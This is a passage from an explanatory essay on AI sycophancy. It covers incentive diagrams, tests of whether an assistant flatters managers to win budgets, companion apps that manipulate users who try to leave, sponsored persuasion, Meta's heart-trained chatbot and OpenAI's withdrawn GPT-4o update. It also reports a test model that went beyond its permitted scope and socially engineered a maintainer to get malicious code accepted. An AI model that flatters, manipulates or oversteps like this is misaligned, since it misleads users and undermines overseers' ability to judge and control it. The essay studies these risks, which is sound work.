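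Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive on *X* exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through *X* to something the system is rewarded for, so a reviewer can check for one by tracing arrows. In their example, a system recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts change the user's opinions and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system has an incentive to influence opinions, for example by stirring up emotions that make clicks easier to predict. When the assistant is rewarded for present approval or present benefit, no path runs from the budget to the reward. Counting later benefit creates a path, and handing the decision to the committee breaks it between goodwill and the budget.

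The definition excludes side effects. If every optimal policy increases the budget but the budget doesn't affect the reward, there is no instrumental control incentive. The assistant whose habit of praise brings in money by accident is an example.

The method has limits, some of which Everitt and colleagues point out. It can't compare the strength of incentives. If the larger budget adds only 0.5, the candid review does better than the flattering one, by 0.90 to 0.75, but the assistant still has an incentive to influence the budget, because it would do even better if its candid review were as likely to win the grant as the flattering one. The method also relies on a correct diagram. A developer who doesn't know that usage figures determine next year's computing allowance will leave out the arrow between them. And a path through the budget doesn't show whether the assistant would win it by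 flattery, because good reviews can persuade managers too.

### Cutting the link

A diagram can show that an assistant would gain from influencing the budget, but not that it flatters for that reason. To identify the reason, Ward and three colleagues proposed a definition of intention in 2023 that refers only to behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates the definition with a simple game. A weak player would rather retreat, but it defends its position so that its opponent, who attacks only weak players, will think it is strong. The weak player would retreat if the opponent were certain not to attack, so by this definition it defends in order to prevent the attack.

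Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) developed the idea in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In the simplest version, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would become just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed to follow it too. Their example is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. Bob intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. He would still start the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it.

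The flattering assistant earns 1.25. If a candid review gave it the same chance of a budget as a flattering one, it would earn 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.55 by being candid. Candour would then be at least as good as flattery, so the assistant intends to get the budget. The failing warehouse, as in the example of Alice's car, is a side effect that the assistant does not intend. An assistant can give harmful advice for reasons that don't include the harm, so checking whether it intends to harm anyone would miss the problem.

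The practical test is to stop the resource from depending on whether the manager is pleased, and see whether the flattery stops. The rule considers only how much pleasing the manager changes the chance of getting the resource, so a company can run the test by promising the budget in advance, ruling it out, or giving the decision to someone who never sees the conversation. Ward and colleagues proved that this kind of test gives the same answer as looking at the agent's own beliefs and goals, provided the agent always adapts optimally and changes its behaviour only when that makes it strictly better off. Current language models only approximate such an agent.

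*Ingratiation: Experimental Evidence* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2014) reports a version of this test on students in Lyon, in groups of four. Three answered quiz questions, and the fourth awarded one of them 10 points and the other two 5 each. Before the award, the three learned the fourth's opinion on a topic such as reggae or a carbon tax, and could privately change the opinion they had given earlier. In another condition, the points were assigned at random, so changing an opinion could not affect the award.

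Among players whose opinions had differed from the fourth player's, 56.6% of responses moved closer when that player decided the award, compared with 31.6% when the award was random. On an index from 0 for no movement to 1 for complete agreement, the average was 0.42 when the player decided and 0.19 when the award was random. The researchers conclude that most of the conformity was strategic, but making the award random removed about 55% of it as measured by the index and only about 44% as measured by the share of responses. The rest could come from a taste for agreeing or from real doubt about one's own opinion. Charging players a point to change their opinion also reduced ingratiation, as the inequality would predict. An AI system may well give a similarly mixed result, with only some of its flattery depending on the resource.

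Ward and colleagues tried their version of the test on GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, in a handful of conversations. They told it to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints until the user said the word, then stopped, but it kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead. In another trial, they told it that the user would only say "banana" after saying "monkey", and it tried to elicit "monkey" first. So the test can detect something that a model pursues only as a means, as the assistant would pursue a budget. These are demonstrations, though, and the researchers had told the model its goal explicitly.

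In one trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when asked, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, naming the explosive made the model recognize what the text was, or gave more weight to its training against harm. The same error could occur if a tester tells the assistant "your budget is already settled" and compares the result with a conversation that never mentions money. Both conversations should mention the budget and differ only in who decides it.

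Flattery can also have two causes, each sufficient on its own. Suppose the reward counts benefit in both periods plus twice the manager's present approval. If the committee grants the budget, flattery still scores higher than candour, 2.55 to 2.45, because of the approval. If the manager grants the budget but approval no longer counts, flattery scores higher, 1.25 to 1.10, because of the budget. Candour scores higher only if the committee grants the budget and approval doesn't count. A tester who cut only the link to the budget would therefore wrongly conclude that the budget had no influence. To handle such cases, Ward and colleagues' full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that together explain the choice. A tester can do the same by cutting links in combination.

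A finished system may also keep flattering people because flattery led to some other result in training, even if it no longer does. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent that learned to play the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still went to the far right. By the behavioural definition, it never intended to get the coin, although collecting the coin was the point of the game. Likewise, an assistant trained where pleased managers always granted budgets could learn just to please managers, and keep doing so after a committee takes over the budgets. In the test, its flattery would then look like a habit. To learn whether the budgets created that habit, a company would have to train two copies, one where pleasing managers led to budgets and one where it didn't, which is much more expensive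 than testing a finished system.

### If the flattery does more good than harm

When the manager grants the budget, flattery produces a total benefit of 1.25 and candour produces 1.10. Someone could reasonably ask what is wrong with flattery here, since the manager gets worse advice about one warehouse but many other people get help they would otherwise have missed.

These totals leave out what else the money could have done. The manager granted the budget after a misleading review gave them a wrong idea of how good the assistant's work is. Flattery raises the chance that the assistant gets the money by 0.3 and lowers the chance that it goes elsewhere by the same amount. If the best alternative would add *w*, flattery increases the company's total benefit only when 0.3 × (1.5 − *w*) is greater than 0.3. This requires *w* to be below 0.5, so the larger budget must be worth more than three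 times as much as the best alternative.

The 1.5 is also uncertain outside the example, because the assistant has to predict the later benefit when it decides how to review a plan, based on whatever training taught it about the value of budgets. If it predicts 1.5 and the true figure is 0.5, it will flatter and produce 0.75 where candour would have produced 0.90. The manager's decision was supposed to catch such mistakes, and flattery weakens that check. The errors don't balance out, because an assistant that underestimates the value of a budget stays candid.

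It doesn't help much that the assistant and the manager want the same thing. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) analyses an adviser whose preferences are identical to the decision maker's. If the decision maker suspects the adviser of bias, the adviser can have a reason to lie now to look unbiased and have more influence later. When the adviser cares enough about this reputation, the advice conveys no information in equilibrium, where each side responds as well as it can to the other. The result doesn't carry over exactly, because Morris's adviser wants to seem unbiased and the assistant wants to be liked, but it shows that a good motive like the assistant's can still lead to useless advice.

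The objection holds in some small cases. *When and How Ingratiation Boosts Coworker-Directed Cooperative Behavior* notes that ingratiation doesn't have to involve deception, and a true compliment on the plan's clear layout does the manager very little harm, even if the assistant gives it with the budget in mind. For anything larger, the assistant has an honest alternative. It can point out the missing staff costs, then say that a larger budget would let it support five hundred more people and explain how it arrived at that number. A manager who finds the argument convincing can grant the money knowing what it is for.

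## Listing what pleased users can give, and who receives it

Before anyone can check whether an assistant flatters people to gain a resource, they have to notice that people can give it that resource. This is easy in the warehouse case, where the resource is a budget. It is harder with a companion app, whose users spend another half hour on it without thinking of that time as something they give, or with an office agent whose user lets it send emails unchecked because they are tired of approving each one. Developers can list such resources before training starts, when it is still easy to change what the reward measures or who decides whether to grant them.

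### Drawing up the inventory

A developer can list what users give by going through everything they agree to while using the system, such as consent screens, renewals, approval prompts and budget requests, and writing down what each agreement gives away. This is easier than starting from a list of resources. Users also give some things without a visible decision, for example by staying in a conversation or no longer checking the system's work, so the developer has to look for those separately.

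Each entry needs to name who can grant the benefit, which is often not the person in the conversation. A parent may pay for a teenager's companion app. A finance committee may set an assistant's budget without seeing any reviews, but if it reads satisfaction scores from the managers, flattering the managers still affects the budget.

The list should also record who receives each resource, because this determines how the resource could reinforce flattery. An agent with access to the sales records can use them in its next task, so a reward for completed tasks already reflects the benefit of that access. A subscription payment goes to the operator, so it affects the model's training only if developers reward revenue or keep the versions that bring in the most.

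The last item is an estimate of how much the grantor's liking for the system changes the decision, which should exclude the effect of a good case. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information. They acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice, as when a fitness coach cites the health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

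Here is a short inventory for three imaginary products. The last column contains guesses, which the developer should replace with measurements.

| System | What people can give | Who grants it | Who receives it | How much liking matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Another half hour of conversation | The user | The operator, through adverts and subscriptions | A lot, since company is what the app sells |
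| Companion app | A renewed subscription | The user, or a parent who pays | The operator | A lot for the user, less for the parent |
| Companion app | Private details | The user | Both: the operator stores them and the system uses them in later replies | A lot, and more as trust grows |
| Shopping assistant | The purchase of a sponsored product | The shopper | The operator and the seller | Some |
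| Shopping assistant | Permission to buy without asking | The shopper | The system | Some, though convenience may matter more |
| Workplace agent | Access to sales records | The manager, or an IT department with written rules | The system | Some for the manager, little for the IT department |
| Workplace agent | Permission to send emails unchecked | The employee it works for | The system | A lot, because checking is tedious |
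| Workplace agent | A larger computing budget | The manager, or a finance committee | The system, and the supplier that sells the computing time | Some for the manager, none for a committee that sees only audited results |

The table lists the grantor in a separate column because, as the workplace rows show, who controls a resource affects whether flattery can secure it. Flattery could get a system access to sales records if the manager controls them, but is unlikely to if the IT department does. Researchers have run experiments on several of the resources in this table, but few varied how much people liked the system.

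### Time

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and most earn more when people talk for longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. In 200 short chats on each app, a language model played the user and said goodbye after four exchanges. Across five of the apps, the researchers classified 37.4% of replies to the goodbye as manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, some hinted at a secret or a selfie, and some described grabbing the user by the arm.

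The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation and was the only one of the six without premium add-ons. One app is not enough evidence that the business model explains the difference, but Flourish does show that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them.

The researchers then tested whether these replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The companion answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies copied from the apps. After the plain farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. After "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The paper's headline figure is a rise in engagement of up to 14 times, but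 the extra time in this comparison was only 82 seconds.

So wording alone can keep people talking after they have decided to leave, but this probably wasn't ingratiation. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply made them more curious without making them enjoy the conversation more, and it worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. The neediest reply ("I exist solely for you, remember?") gained the least time of the five. Other participants who read that exchange rated their intention to stop using such an app at 70 out of 100, compared with 46 for a neutral goodbye. The "one more thing" reply didn't raise that rating.

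Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, found something closer to ingratiation. They interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. Many of the companions pleaded and coaxed, and one threatened suicide when its user wanted to break up, which scared her off AI relationships. But participants also said they came back because the companion agreed with them. One woman turned to hers more often because it reliably took her side against her boyfriend. Another participant thought $40 was well spent on a companion that claimed to be autistic too and to have a family that didn't understand. Jones described both tactics, agreement and favourable self-presentation. The study can show how flattery might keep people coming back, but it can't estimate how often this happens, because it had only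 16 volunteers and the researchers approached some of them because they had posted publicly about their relationships.

The best causal evidence comes from experiments by Cheng and colleagues, reported in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Participants trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its responses as higher in quality, and were more willing to use it again. The researchers varied the sycophancy itself, so it caused these differences. They measured willingness to return, though, and people who say they would use a product again don't always do so.

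### Money

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI model with 18 professional fundraisers. People had a text conversation with the AI or a fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

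The researchers had told the model to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, so flattery was not its assigned method. Participants found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the fundraisers. But they also rated it higher on all seven mechanisms the researchers thought might drive giving, so the ratings do little to identify a cause. The money went to a charity, and neither the model nor its operator gained anything.

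However, information may not be what moves people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults, that tested whether conversations with AI could get people to sign real petitions and donate money. The second compared eight strategies, including emotional appeals, helping people plan how they would act, and building up from small commitments. All eight raised the share of people who signed, by 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. Giving facts about the issue had the smallest effect on signing, although it was among the best ways to change opinions.

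Flattery was not one of the eight strategies. It might well have worked about as well as the others, since such different strategies had such similar effects, but that is a guess. A firmer finding is that effects on opinion did not correlate with effects on signing in either experiment. To estimate the inventory's last column, a company therefore has to count what users hand over rather than ask them what they think of the system.

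Sales have become a practical concern because chatbots now carry advertising. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026, and they reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. The paper also describes an earlier study in which most of 23 leading models, after a soft nudge, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. The paper's own remedy is for the user to briefly ask for a table, which defeated sponsored recommendations in the twelve models tested.

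*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how people respond to this kind of steering. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of people would choose one by chance.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
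| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

People were more satisfied with every version of the chatbot than with the search engine. But the chatbot that only showed sponsored books first did not sell significantly more of them than the search engine did, so making shopping more pleasant was not enough to change what people bought. Instructing the chatbot to persuade did increase sales of sponsored books. A chatbot with that instruction can praise the book, the reader's taste or both, and comparing the versions does not separate the effects of the two kinds of praise.

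Only 22.3% of the people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias, and labels did not significantly reduce its success. This supports the earlier conjecture that the ingratiator's dilemma protects people less well against software. Shoppers expect a salesperson to want a sale, but even those who had read a warning seem not to have applied it to the chatbot's advice.

Outside experiments, the figures are harder to interpret. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) cites a survey of 2,338 American adults in which 57.5% of those who used AI at least occasionally said they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation, and the same share said they had decided against a purchase because of what a chatbot told them. The paper notes that these are recollections covering all their chatbot use and don't show what caused any particular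 purchase. The decisions against buying also matter for the inventory, because an assistant rewarded for sales would lose reward each time its advice led someone not to buy.

### Opinions

Users' opinions are a resource when they let the system or its operator do more, for instance if users come to oppose a law that would restrict the operator. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested with 3,160 people whether a chatbot in everyday use could gradually shift opinions. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

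Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. Both groups had already spent weeks with a chatbot, so familiarity can't explain the difference. The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, which may be rare with economic policy, while the open conversation was entirely about it. The researchers did not vary how likeable the chatbot was, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect from eight weeks of flattery.

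There is better evidence on why open conversations work. In the experiments that also covered donations, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI moved people's views on policy 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. When they coached the debaters and restricted the AI to messages as short and slow as a debater's, its advantage disappeared. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12, and this number predicted persuasion very closely across all the groups in the study. The restriction also lowered participants' ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much they learned, by almost twice as much as their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was. The AI seems to have persuaded people mostly by giving them information. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, so the information did not have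 to be true.

The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that there is no evidence of real-world AI persuasion to match what studies find. This is fairly reassuring about resources that depend on a lasting change of mind, but less so about one-time decisions such as donations, because the charity keeps the money after the donor's enthusiasm has gone.

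### Personal data

To sign a petition in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people had to enter a name and email address and agree to receive updates from the campaign. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. A few minutes of persuasion can therefore get people to give away contact details, at least for a cause. Again, the experiments don't show that people did so because they liked the AI.

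A companion app can ask users for more, and it can wait until they trust it. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that a request for information can become more persuasive once trust has developed. Their position paper doesn't test this claim, but the claim is plausible enough to justify the guess in the companion app's third row.

Users may not notice the flattery that comes before the request. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), 34 people saw pairs of chatbot responses, one manipulative and one neutral. They readily objected to intrusions on their privacy but often missed flattery or accepted it as ordinary chatbot politeness. A company that relies on complaints would probably hear about an overly personal request but not about the weeks of compliments that made people willing to answer it.

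### Permissions, budgets and access

In the experiments so far, the gains went to companies, campaigners or a charity. The resources that matter most for a workplace agent go to the system itself, and there is very little direct evidence about these. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports one case in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). In the summer of 2026, a model in one of its tests went beyond its permitted scope to solve a cybersecurity challenge. Among other things, it used social engineering on the human maintainer of an open-source project to try to get malicious code accepted. Social engineering can mean impersonation or false urgency as well as flattery, so the incident shows that a model will sometimes try to manipulate a person to get access, but not that it tries to be liked.

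Some indirect evidence suggests flattery would work here. People win board seats with it, and the participants in Fogg and Nass's experiment worked longer for a computer that had helped them. But a manager who grants access to sales records has more to lose than someone who gives a computer a few minutes of help, and may think harder before agreeing.

Permissions also differ from donations in how long they last. If a manager grants an agent access while in a good mood, the agent usually keeps it after the mood passes, until someone revokes it. Even a brief effect of flattery could therefore have lasting results, so the inventory should record when each permission expires.

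A company can measure the last column for its own agent with a small trial. It could randomly give managers either a candid or a flattering review of a plan they wrote, have the agent request a larger budget, and count how many in each group approve. Managers who got the flattering review should also get the candid one before acting on the plan. With 100 managers in each group, the trial would measure the difference in approval rates to within about 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to be useful, because in the earlier worked example flattery became worthwhile only when it raised the chance of a grant by more than 20 points.

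A third group should get the candid review and an honest explanation of what the larger budget would pay for. If these managers approve the request as often as the flattered ones do, the agent can gain as much by making an honest case as by flattering them.

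## Choosing the signal: approval, reactions or wellbeing

After reading the assistant's review of the warehouse plan, the manager might click a thumbs-up, tap a heart, come back the next day with another plan, or say in a survey six months later that things are going well. A developer can train on any of these signals, which differ in how soon they arrive and in what can produce them without helping the manager.

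| Signal | How developers collect it | What raises it falsely | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' comparisons | Paid raters choose the better of two answers | Agreement, a confident tone | Soon after the answer |
| Thumbs up or down | Users click a button | Agreement, praise | Within seconds |
| Hearts | Users attach an emoji to a reply | Cheerfulness, warm farewells | Within seconds |
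| Return visits | The company counts who comes back | Flattery, attachment | Days or weeks later |
| Wellbeing | Users answer follow-up questions | A good mood on the day, lowered expectations, silence from unhappy users | Weeks or months later |
| Ratings in hindsight | Raters judge an answer after seeing a simulated result | Errors in the simulation | Soon after the answer |

Companies like clicks because they are plentiful and cheap to collect. Two companies have described in some detail what happened when they trained on them.

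### Hearts at Meta

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to attach a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to earn more hearts.

They wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To test the link, they looked at which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, controlling for things like how many prompts each person had sent. A ten-point rise in a user's first-day rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

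These differences are small. If 40% of new users would otherwise stay, 8% higher odds means about 42% do. Ten percentage points is also a very large change in a reaction that users give to roughly one reply in a thousand. The link is only a correlation, and people who enjoy chatting to an AI are likely both to give hearts and to come back.

The team then trained a reward model to predict hearts, using a million replies, each with up to ten earlier turns of the conversation and a label for whether the user had given a heart. Because hearts are so rare, the team oversampled replies with hearts to make up 10% of the examples. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. It was even better at comparing whole chatbots. Across ten earlier versions, its average score for a version's replies to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated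 at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried that version.

The predictor was very good at predicting hearts but poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also tended to score proper refusals lower, because users rarely give them hearts.

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot from the same Llama 3 model. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in all three, and varied only the weight on hearts. A reward model trained on expert annotators' comparisons scored helpfulness. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

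| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise starts from a very low base, going from 1,000 hearts per million replies to about 1,280. Han and colleagues give the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward model's score are hard to interpret because its zero point is arbitrary. Under the usual formula for reward models, a gap of 0.25 means that raters would prefer a typical answer from the original version to one from the most heavily trained version about 56% of the time. That is a modest loss on each answer, but it seems large for a gain of 280 hearts per million replies, unless each heart represents many satisfied people who didn't react.

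The most visible change was that replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Both heart-trained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. People often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts learned to end conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye, and it did the same on each later turn.

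Companion apps, most of which earn more from longer chats, did the opposite and pleaded with users to stay. Users tend to give heart reactions at the end of a chat. A developer who knows when in a conversation people tend to give a signal can therefore guess quite a lot about how a system will exploit it.

The reward depended only on single replies, so this was pleasing people for direct reward rather than instrumental ingratiation. It was also fairly harmless, but simulated training on user feedback has produced much more harmful behavior.

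As a remedy, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, but they left this for later work. Their experiment used separate prompts for each reward, so the model faced no helpfulness penalty for a needless goodbye when it was training for hearts. With the constraint, a mid-conversation goodbye would earn nothing, however many hearts it was likely to get. This would probably stop the goodbyes, but I expect it would do less against flattery, because the helpfulness model also learned from people's preferences, and people can find a flattering answer helpful.

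### Thumbs at OpenAI

OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. The fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

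A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1.5 points above the candid one. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the candid answer gets the higher combined reward, because its weighted advantage is 0.7 against 0.45. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the flattering answer gets the higher reward, by 0.675 to 0.55, even though the main signal still has the larger weight.

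The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and launched the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

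*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure inside the company. Of the several candidates staff tested for the update, users preferred the responses of one called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user, but the company released it anyway.

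Return visits and users' preferences both favoured the sycophantic model, so the slower signal didn't reveal the problem the faster one had caused. Professional testers noticed it, which fits the finding that observers see through flattery more easily than its targets do. Ordinary users noticed too once enough of them were using the model, and complaints began as soon as the update was public. One user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" got a reply that the idea had potential.

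According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rollback restored a version from late March, which was one of the versions that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. The company kept it because it didn't want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding.

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks it is risky to train on thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI defends the signal by arguing that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A compromise would be to use thumbs-down ratings to prompt investigation and keep thumbs-up ratings out of the reward. Investigation matters because users might give a thumbs-down to an answer they didn't want to hear, as the manager might when told about the missing staff costs.

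By contrast, OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This would help if people eventually tired of flattery, and many do, but some GPT-4o users stayed devoted to it. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced it would retire the model in February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day. Many of them protested, and fans had already persuaded OpenAI to keep it once before. These people would count as a success on a measure of long-term satisfaction.

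The loyalty of pleased users can also keep a model running, as it did when GPT-4o's developer wanted to shut it down. There is no evidence that GPT-4o flattered anyone for this purpose, and the benefit seems to have been a side effect of its habit of pleasing people.

### Users trust the AI that flatters them

OpenAI knew that users liked the update but had not measured how the flattery affected them. Cheng and colleagues measured both in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 covers 11 AI models and three experiments with 2,405 people.

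The researchers tested the models partly on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had decided the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. The models also affirmed the actions in 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as lying about having sent documents or copying a supervisor's signature onto other work.

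In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read either a sycophantic reply or one that took the community's side. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat. After the sycophantic chat, people rated themselves about 25% more in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

They still preferred the model that did this. Depending on the experiment, people rated sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model 6% to 9% more, and rated themselves about 13% more likely to use it again. A developer who trained on quality ratings or return visits would therefore push the model in the wrong direction while both measures improved.

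Making a model less gushing, which was the obvious fault of Meta's heart-trained versions, may not remove the problem. Cheng and colleagues compared a warm, human-like style with a neutral, machine-like one and found no significant difference in how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Whether people thought the reply came from a person or an AI didn't matter either. Flattery can be dry, as in an example from Stanford Report (2026). A user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, and the model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". Participants often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

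The experiments compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery. This hardly matters for training, since the model earns a better rating by agreeing in either case. All the participants lived in the United States.

The human baseline is easier to dispute. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a critic, accepts that any single baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an outside opinion, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. The original study compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the dispute, and a close friend might take the user's side more often. This makes the figure of 49% more affirmation than humans less certain, but it doesn't affect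 the experiments on how sycophancy affects people.

### Rewarding wellbeing

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI companies should offer at least one mode that they train and evaluate for users' long-term wellbeing. Users could opt in to it for help with relationships, habits or hard decisions. Immediate preference would remain the objective for tasks like coding and summarising, where users can usually tell straight away whether an answer is good.

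A developer of such a mode has to choose when to measure wellbeing, whose wellbeing to count, and what role the assistant should play. Each choice affects how much the assistant could gain by being liked.

Current training mostly relies on what users think at the end of a reply. Anderson and colleagues would ask them later about things like regret, clarity and progress towards goals. They give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for several weeks can stop the person from facing the situation, and no rating of a single reply would reveal this.

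A reward that counts only the user ignores the other person in a quarrel, who misses out on an apology when the AI takes the user's side. Adding everyone's wellbeing to the reward is fairer, but it gives the assistant a reason to flatter a manager so that it can support five hundred more employees. Anderson and colleagues would add constraints on harm to others, which are safer in this respect because the assistant can't make up for breaking them by doing good elsewhere.

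Users would pick a role for the assistant: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would explain any disagreement briefly, and the user could overrule it or change its role. This arrangement lets the assistant say things the user may not want to hear, but it can do its long-term work as a coach only while the user keeps it in that role. If the reward covers the next six months, the assistant may earn more by being less candid so that the user keeps it as a coach. A developer can't solve this by taking the choice away, because users should be free to dismiss a coach.

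Companies already measure usage, but they can't treat high usage as a sign that users are doing well. In a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use does harm, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more.

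Anderson and colleagues propose asking follow-up questions days or weeks later and using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. They suggest using these measures first to evaluate systems, and using them for training only after the measures have been validated.

### Crediting a late result to an early reply

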